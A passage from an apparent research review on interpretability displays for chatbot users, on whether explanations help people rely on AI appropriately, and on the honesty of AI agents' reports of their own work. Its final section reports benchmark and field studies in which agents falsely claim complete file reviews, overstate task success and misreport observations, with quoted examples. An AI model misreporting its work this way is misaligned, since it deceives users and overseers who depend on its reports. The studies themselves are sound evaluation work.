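The displays may also have limited overconfidence. By the end of the study, people without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = .046), although they had not become more accurate. People with a display reported no significant increase. But a barely significant increase in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. Trust also rose only in the group without a display, which fits poorly with the 2025 study's idea that such charts increase trust.

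### PatchLens: letting people run the interventions

Lincroft and colleagues gave people with no AI background direct access to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model ran on a remote research service, so participants needed only a web browser.

PatchLens displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's activation there. Users can perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another, and a third grid shows the result. Thirty-two people followed a guided tutorial in PatchLens. Another 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that runs GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and shows how the model's parts fit together.

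Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which makes a sizeable advantage for PatchLens unlikely. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 answers or more, so it doesn't establish whether participants learned more from one tool or equally from both.

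Some of the gap may come from the test. One question referred to the model's "weights", a term that Transformer Explainer taught but the PatchLens tutorial did not. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start.

The groups differed far more in how they used the tools. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 participants wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. The design of PatchLens encouraged this, because it displays nothing until someone runs a prompt and its tutorial suggested that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a ready-made example. Still, many participants adapted the lessons to their own questions. One exercise asked the model about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that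 the only information it has about a user is what is in its prompt. A participant changed the question to "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

Using an intervention may also make people feel that they understand more than they do. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. But they answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% in the other group. Their self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one topic in the other group. Comparing ratings with accuracy is rough, because a rating out of 5 has no natural equivalent as a percentage of correct answers.

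PatchLens users reported somewhat lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. PatchLens users complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for usability. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study doesn't measure how much either group learned.

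### Liking, trust, knowledge and prediction

The four studies measured different things, and success on one doesn't imply success on another.

| Interface | Liking | Trust | Knowledge of how models work | Predicting or judging the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | 11 of 19 enjoyed it and wanted it again | Depended on how accurate the guesses were, and often fell when people found stereotypes | No test | No test |
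| Neural Transparency | Very high ratings | Higher at the end, but no larger rise | No test | No gain in confidence |
| Live trait scores | Above-average usability | No rise with a display | No test | Modestly smaller errors, measured against the model's own scores |
| PatchLens | No clear advantage over the other tool | No test | Inconclusive | No test |

Liking is the easiest of these to achieve and the weakest evidence that a display is useful. People rated the Neural Transparency chart nearly 6 out of 7 but behaved like people who had never seen it. Neural Transparency suggests that the task was too easy, since almost any sensible instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that people may need more practice. Both explanations are possible, but neither is a reason to count the high ratings as success.

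Knowing how a model works doesn't necessarily lead people to make better decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, but made them ignore more of the right ones.

The study of live scores came closest to testing prediction. In a stronger version, people would predict the chatbot's next reply, or its answer to a changed question, and researchers would compare the predictions with what it wrote. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test like this with language models as observers, and none of their internal tools helped. People might do better with a few simple scores than those models did with long descriptions, but nobody has yet shown this.

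### Choosing what to display

In both studies of chatbot character, the researchers decided which traits users saw. They cut the list from eight traits to six for the live display, to avoid overwhelming people. They also chose the colours, and marked "romantic" in red because of concerns about emotional dependence on companion chatbots. Some users of those chatbots want romance and would colour it green. A company that designed its own display could leave out sycophancy.

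Software can choose the dimensions instead. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that generates several responses to a prompt, finds the main ways the model's activations differ between them, and gives each a label and a slider. Sixteen people tried it with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The tool can offer options that users hadn't thought of, but its labels can be wrong, as can any other description of activations. It also won't create a slider for a trait, such as flattery, that is equally strong in every response.

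Designers also have to choose between a simple display and one that shows history. In the multi-turn study, people with the live display looked at it more often than people with the static chart, but found it less clear. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, found that people preferred interactive displays to static ones and that explanations written by an AI model helped non-experts follow technical results. Participants' understanding did not correlate significantly with their previous experience of language models, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the tool lowered the barrier for beginners. But the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that beginners understood the results as well as experienced users did, and the AI-written explanations could themselves be wrong.

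PatchLens suggests some more practical rules. A failed patch can inform a researcher but look like a broken tool to a beginner, so the tutorial starts with examples its designers have already tested. The designers also put each warning about a method's limits next to the result it applies to, since people won't connect the two if the warning appears elsewhere.

### When a reading is wrong

The way a display presents its scores can cause a false alarm, which might make someone distrust good advice, or false reassurance, which might keep them talking to a chatbot that is harming them. Hovering over a wedge in the trait charts brings up a percentage that shows where the score falls between limits the researchers found in their own tests, but many people would take it for a probability. "Honest" is also a risky label for the opposite of "sycophantic", because a model that doesn't flatter can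 still be wrong.

A sycophancy score may track agreement in general, in which case it would warn users even when the chatbot rightly agreed with them. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for sycophancy, deception and high-stakes situations in the same Llama model that the live display used. They included correct agreement among their examples of candid replies, so that a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would make mistakes.

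They also found that the best layer, and the best way of combining activations from several tokens, depended on the behaviour and the data. The simple difference between averages, which both trait displays use, was better for steering than for detection when the behaviour was deception or high stakes, but better for detection when it was sycophancy. A designer therefore can't validate a display on empathy and assume that its other scores are equally good. Each trait needs its own test on conversations unlike those used to build it, and a trait that fails should not appear as a wedge like the others.

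### Showing people what a system has guessed about them

Models can infer personal characteristics from small clues. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions lifting heavy weights and then asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model has to fill in fields such as gender, occupation and religion, so the researchers can trace how it arrives at each answer. People rarely ask for this, and in ordinary use the model may never state its guesses. But *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adapt their answers to such cues even when the user has disclosed nothing directly.

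The best argument for a dashboard like TalkTuner is that people can't object to a model's guess about them if they don't know about it. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that once a model outputs a guess about someone's demographics, other software may store it or act on it, creating a profile that the person can't inspect, correct or opt out of.

But a dashboard can create the same danger. It turns a pattern spread over thousands of numbers into a line such as "lower income, 85%", which a company can store and a colleague can read over the user's shoulder. A user who corrects a wrong guess also gives the company the true answer. One TalkTuner participant thought people with low socioeconomic status might be uncomfortable having to select "low".

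Some users can't correct the gender the system assigns them. The Harvard researchers originally included non-binary as a gender, but removed it because the training conversations they generated and the resulting probes were poor. One problem was that these confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The final version could therefore only misclassify a non-binary user.

A safer control would let people tell the system to ignore an attribute without revealing it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* cites research on hiring in which neutralising the model's internal directions for personal attributes reduced bias more than instructing it not to discriminate. It also cites evidence that testing one attribute at a time can miss the effects of overlapping identities. A dashboard with separate bars for age and gender could look harmless on both and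 still not show how the model treats older women. Such readings should be off until the user asks for them, and the provider should delete them when the conversation ends.

### Would the results carry over to leading models?

Three of the four studies used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, partly because models this small respond quickly enough for a live conversation. PatchLens used a 70-billion-parameter model, which is also well behind today's leading systems. Karny and colleagues caution that their trait directions, and perhaps their findings about users, apply only to the model they tested.

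Calculating a trait score would still take little compute in a larger model, but interpreting the score might be harder. The live display uses one activation from just before the reply begins. Many leading models now generate a long chain of thought before they answer, and their state can change as they do. A reading taken before thousands of words of reasoning may give users little information about the answer.

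Users might also benefit less from displays as assistants become steadier, because the displays helped most with the erratic role-playing character. But if stronger models are better at inferring who they are talking to, a dashboard like TalkTuner, which shows the model's guesses about the user, would become more accurate but also more intrusive.

Ten-minute conversations with paid volunteers are a poor guide to how people would use a companion chatbot they talk to every evening for months. Over that time, they may lose interest in a chart or get better at using it. Conklin and North propose starting with open-weight models that can output their internal readings, while providers of closed models release selected readings. A long trial on an open-weight companion service could show whether people still look at the display after a month and whether it changes what they do.

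The provider of a closed model would control both the scores and the chart. Karny and colleagues point out that a provider could lower the displayed sycophancy to make its chatbot's answers seem more factual. Users could not detect this, so an outside examiner would need access to the activations to recalculate the scores.

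## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI?

Displays of internal states are mostly meant for judging a chatbot's general character, but users more often have to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Researchers have tried to help with written explanations, visible reasoning, confidence figures and source citations. They aim for calibrated reliance, which means that users accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

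### Counting right and wrong answers separately

To measure calibrated reliance, an experimenter shows people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and counts how often they accept each kind. A single figure for trust or agreement can hide what matters, as in this made-up case of a person who judges 100 answers:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
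| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 70 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 80 |

With explanations, the person trusts the AI more, agrees with it more often and makes more correct decisions, but catches only 4 of the 20 errors instead of 10. The person accepts 16 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, so the explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.7 times (16/6) as harmful as rejecting a right one. At the same acceptance rates, the explanations would reduce correct decisions from 62.5 to 57.5 per 100 if only half of the AI's answers were right.

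Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging people's reliance on an AI by outcomes. Someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, yet this method counts deferring as a failure whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether people rely on themselves or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right given what they know at the time. That is a fairer test of a person's judgment, but outcomes are still the best way to find out which of two displays leads people to miss more errors.

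### Written explanations

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, along with a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (supporting details), and some with links to sources.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that people could not check for themselves. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Again half the answers were wrong, and 25 participants saw each version of the display.

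| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
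| | Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the first study, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

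Explanations sometimes exposed an error. In one wrong answer, the AI stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but in their data the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They say the arguments for and against were the only display that improved both rates, though the summary also improved both slightly. Showing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, but with about 100 judgments behind each figure,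 that is only about one standard error. This approach is promising, but the experiment doesn't establish that it works.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the chains of thought, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

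Explanations can also make people overconfident about what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Explanations of puzzles and of arguments

The same kind of explanation can work well for one task and badly for another. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten puzzles in which they chose the missing piece of a visual pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten. The researchers counted a recovery when a participant rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one, which is harder than only rejecting the wrong one.

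Students who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students who saw the model's probability for each option. Each group had 20 students, and each student faced four errors. Students with explanations accepted somewhat more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that explanations substantially suppress recovery and that probabilities do significantly better. They reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but the test statistic was the same as the one for accuracy, which suggests a mix-up. In the revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the overall difference in recovery between conditions has p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The revised conclusion is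 more cautious: no single kind of support was best for every task. The gap may well be real, but groups of 20 are too small to be sure.

In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the image. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

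Explanations did much better when another 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
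| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

One possible reason is that a reader can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but has to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative for the LSAT, because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The two studies used different models too, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the paper again gives identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so it is unclear whether the recovery result is statistically significant.

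### Ways of laying out reasoning

The layout of a model's reasoning might affect how well people can check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning, with 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 produced a correct solution to each problem in every format, and the researchers planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation, in some of the solutions.

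| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

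The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors, while plain steps were the best. But the vote was close, at 13 to 11. The false-alarm rates are also based on few judgments. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five false alarms.

The formats were also not all tested on the same mix of problems, because the researchers could plant errors in only two of them for factual questions. Participants saw all six solutions to the same problem and could have spotted an error by comparing them. A user normally sees one solution, and a real model's mistake may run consistently through it instead of standing out at one step.

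### Confidence figures and citations

A confidence figure can direct a user's attention to doubtful answers if it is lower when the model is wrong. How uncertainty is displayed also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which marks on words reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their choices about when to rely on the AI. The two experiments' results conflict on whether such marks increase or reduce trust, and neither gives good evidence that the marks help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

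Citations give users something outside the model to check, but many people never look. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants opened no sources. Some said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. The sources were real and relevant, so the benefit of providing sources might shrink or disappear with worse ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked any. When people checked randomly chosen citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

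Showing people a passage from the source may be safer than showing them a model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers about a document. Explanations by a language model made people rely on the answers more and miss errors, while passages retrieved from the document made them rely on the answers less. For lists and summaries, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the document alone, perhaps because a few passages can't show what a summary left out.

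### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Early research on explanations used simpler models, and the explanations usually highlighted influential words or showed how much weight each fact had received. Fok and Weld listed 29 results from such studies and from early work with language models. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five of these results, and in all five the explanation let the reader verify the answer. They propose that letting people verify the answer is what makes an explanation useful for decisions. For example, checking a path drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. Their list can't prove this, because they already knew how the studies had turned out when they classified the explanations.

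*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea with mazes. In the first experiment, 340 people had to pick the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's path. Seeing the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, where it saved less work. In further experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

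This is good evidence that the difficulty of checking matters, but the mazes were unusual because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong. A false written argument may have no such visible flaw, so a reader can easily check every step and still not notice the error. An explanation has to be easy to check and also look different when the answer is wrong.

Even then, people may not bother. By the same cost-benefit reasoning, a check is worth making only if

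cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer

If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a mistake costs £100, checking an answer is worth at most £2 of someone's time. At the 40% error rate in the studies by Cohen and colleagues, it is worth up to £40. People may check less as models improve, and laboratory results with error-prone AIs may overstate how often people would check in practice.

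Several other results fit the proposal. People could use simple arithmetic to spot the contradiction about Brazil, and LSAT students could compare an argument with the question. Explanations that highlight words or show similar examples usually don't let people check a factual claim in this way. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier research in which such explanations did little to help people judge claims but could lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which measures how well justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, found that improving the justifications required relevant information from outside the model.

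But explanations can sometimes help even when they don't let people fully check the AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions, even though Fok and Weld class explanations for this sort of task as uncheckable. An explanation can point out a clue the reader had missed, even if the clue doesn't prove the answer.

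### Designing explanations for people without technical training

A patient may be unable to check something that an engineer can check easily. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 graduate students on a software course to design explanations for a phone-based device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Nurses or volunteers would use the device to examine patients. Each student had to follow either a short policy or a detailed one, with or without a stated purpose. The detailed policy required plain language and evidence that the explanations worked.

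The researchers judged most of the explanations ineffective and largely incomprehensible to people without technical training. Many students used the technical tools well but did not adapt the results for the nurses and patients they had identified as readers. The detailed policy led some students to include more information, but generally not to explain it better. Professional teams that can talk to nurses might do better than students who had two lectures and a lab session on the subject. But the result suggests that legally requiring a "clear and meaningful" explanation, as the EU's AI Act does, won't produce one unless developers also test their explanations on the people who will read them.

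### An argument to examine or a reason to act on

An explanation that helps people check an AI's answer may not need to be faithful to how the AI reached it. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. A justification worked out afterwards can still show that the answer is right.

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply this to language models, and suggest that a model could supply arguments and leave the decision to a person. For example, it might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor choose. But they insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness should complement faithfulness, not replace it.

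These positions are compatible if the reader separates the question of whether a model's answer is right from the question of how the model reached it. A doctor who is only checking a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. But a rejected job applicant who is told they lacked management experience may spend a year acquiring some. If the real cause was a gap in their employment, that year would not change the outcome, however sensible the advice sounded. An employer who accepted the same explanation might leave a discriminatory system in use.

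Treating an explanation as an argument is also risky, because an explanation can leave out contrary evidence even when every statement in it is true. A doctor who checks only the symptoms the model cites may confirm all of them and still miss one that rules out the diagnosis. The doctor therefore also has to check the patient's record, which is easier if the interface shows it beside the explanation.

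## Can users trust an AI agent's report of its own work?

When a chatbot explains an answer, the user can still examine the answer itself. Someone who asks an agent to review 200 files may get back one page of findings and a sentence about how the agent did the job. They didn't watch it work, and reading the files themselves would defeat the purpose of delegating. Yang and colleagues point out that when programmers barely look at the code an agent writes, the agent's report may be their main basis for accepting the work.

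An agent's report of its own work is in one respect easier to check than a model's explanation of its answer. The agent's execution trace usually shows whether it opened a particular file. Finding out whether a fact about an applicant influenced a model's answer takes repeated experiments or a study of the model's activations.

### A test of whether agents read the files

Smyth and colleagues built on this in OverclaimBench, a set of tests they published in September 2026. In each of five tasks, an agent gets a folder of files and has to write a short brief. The tasks are auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing an infrastructure configuration (100), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vetting mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's work from its backlog (519). In the prompts, the researchers ask the agent to describe the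 scope of its review and don't pressure it to hide anything.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight closed models ran in their developers' own agent software, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The closed models left files unread even though every folder would have fit in their context windows. The largest folder would have filled 76% of the smallest window.

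The test is lenient, counting a file as opened on the evidence of a single line found in no other file. If any file stayed unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 used the agent's brief and final message to judge whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading in either of the last two cases.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

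| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed completeness | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
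| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of its 100 runs. In the other 61, it admitted 25 times that it had not opened every file and falsely claimed a complete review 36 times (59%). This was the lowest rate of false claims about incomplete reviews among the 12 models.

Users see only the report, so they need to know how often a claim to have read everything is true. On these tasks, it was true about half the time at best. Even if Opus 5 made that claim in all 39 of its complete runs, it would have been true in only 39 of 75 cases (52%). For all the models together, the same calculation gives at most 366 of 775 (47%).

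Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of completeness among the models that attempted all five tasks, but only because it usually didn't mention that its work was incomplete. A developer that counted only false statements would rank it first.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true but misleading, because compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Opus 5 gave a better report in a run on the proofs. It said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

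### What a false claim can hide

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered the agent's text, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. These additional misses came mostly from unread files, not from the false claim itself. Agents that left files unopened without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. But their readers had a warning and could check the remaining files or ask the agent to continue.

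Opening every file doesn't guarantee a thorough review either. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A count of opened files would also not reveal some failures. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line.

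### Helper agents

Smyth and colleagues measured the effect of handing parts of the reading to helper agents by running six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks another 1,200 times, requiring helpers in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Helpers forbidden | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
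| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that helpers improve coverage but not honesty. The last row, derived from their figures, is more encouraging for users, because the share of all reports that were misleading fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. But when a gap remained, the main agent hardly ever disclosed it. It may not have had the information, since a main agent often depends on what its helpers report. Smyth and colleagues quote documentation for Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

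The instructions may matter as much as the helpers. In the main experiment, Opus 5 used no helpers and opened every file in 39 of 100 runs. When the prompt forbade helpers and told it to do all the work itself, it opened every file in 72. The added instruction may have worked as a request to be thorough, which suggests that the rates in the main experiment depend a good deal on the prompt's wording.

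### Does an agent need to read every file?

A competent reviewer might read the riskiest files closely, search the rest for known problems and skip long lists of constants. An incomplete reading isn't necessarily a bad review, so the 67.9% figure shouldn't be taken as a failure rate. But a reviewer who reads selectively shouldn't claim to have read everything. In one release check, Opus 5 accurately reported that it had read about 100 files in full and run targeted searches on the other 120 or so.

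The objection applies more strongly to the reports that left a gap unmentioned, because a report can describe a sensible selection without listing what it skipped. A reader who accepts the objection can use the stricter figure of 52.8%, the share of incomplete reviews that were explicitly reported as complete.

Another objection is that a language model judged the reports. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and the eight verdicts all agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only left the gap unmentioned, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reports. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be misreading a phrase the same way every time. The counts of opened files don't depend on the judge.

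The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. There are only five, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which may have worsened that model's results. They used large folders partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The results therefore describe long, tedious reviews rather than agents' work in general.

### Reports from real coding sessions

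Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work in a public collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. They took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the records of the work up to that point. At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and 100 contained more than one.

The true share may be higher, because claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute did not count as unfaithful. The logs also come from public projects whose programmers chose to share them, so the rate inside companies could be higher or lower.

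To find out what goes wrong, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims. Users had challenged each claim, the agent had conceded that it was wrong or unsupported, and the researchers could identify the problem from the records.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after its tests passed, but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
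| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for missing sound, although nothing had isolated it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" after a check that had covered the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They also cover only the problems that users caught. A false claim that a program works is easy to catch when the program crashes, but a mistaken technical explanation may go unnoticed, so the true shares could be different.

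Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for its host program, then assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. The plug-in hung the next time the user tried it. Real edits and passed tests make such claims more believable, and someone who checks only that the tests passed will find nothing wrong.

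Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages (median three) to sort out a problem. The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) replying and using tools, and more than 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. These times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, so they don't measure the user's own labour. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software, which would have been frustrating even with an accurate report.

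All these harms come from false claims that somebody noticed. If nobody notices, there is no follow-up to measure, and the harm may appear only when someone builds on the faulty work.

### What users complain about

Other evidence comes from users' own accounts. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site. They were looking for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. Their taxonomy, published in October 2026, has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups:

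- misrepresentation
- overstepping or misjudging the agent's authority
- social failures such as flattery and overconfidence
- passing a check while missing its purpose
- ignoring instructions or plans
- wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time
- exposing private information

False reports of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of the 6,623 failures that a language model identified in the posts. In one example, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later found that it had not updated one of them. Only three kinds of failure were more common: continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course of work (11.5%).

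These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often each failure occurs in agents' work. People post about what annoys them, and they can't post about a false report they still believe. Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, and 14 to 17 of them rated each kind. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it.

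The failures that participants considered most serious, including false reports of actions, tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Participants tended to say they would respond to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand. This is sensible, but it uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

### What developers measure

Developers now test their own models for false reports and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to lead models to misreport their work, for example by claiming to have verified something they haven't. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention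 the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour.

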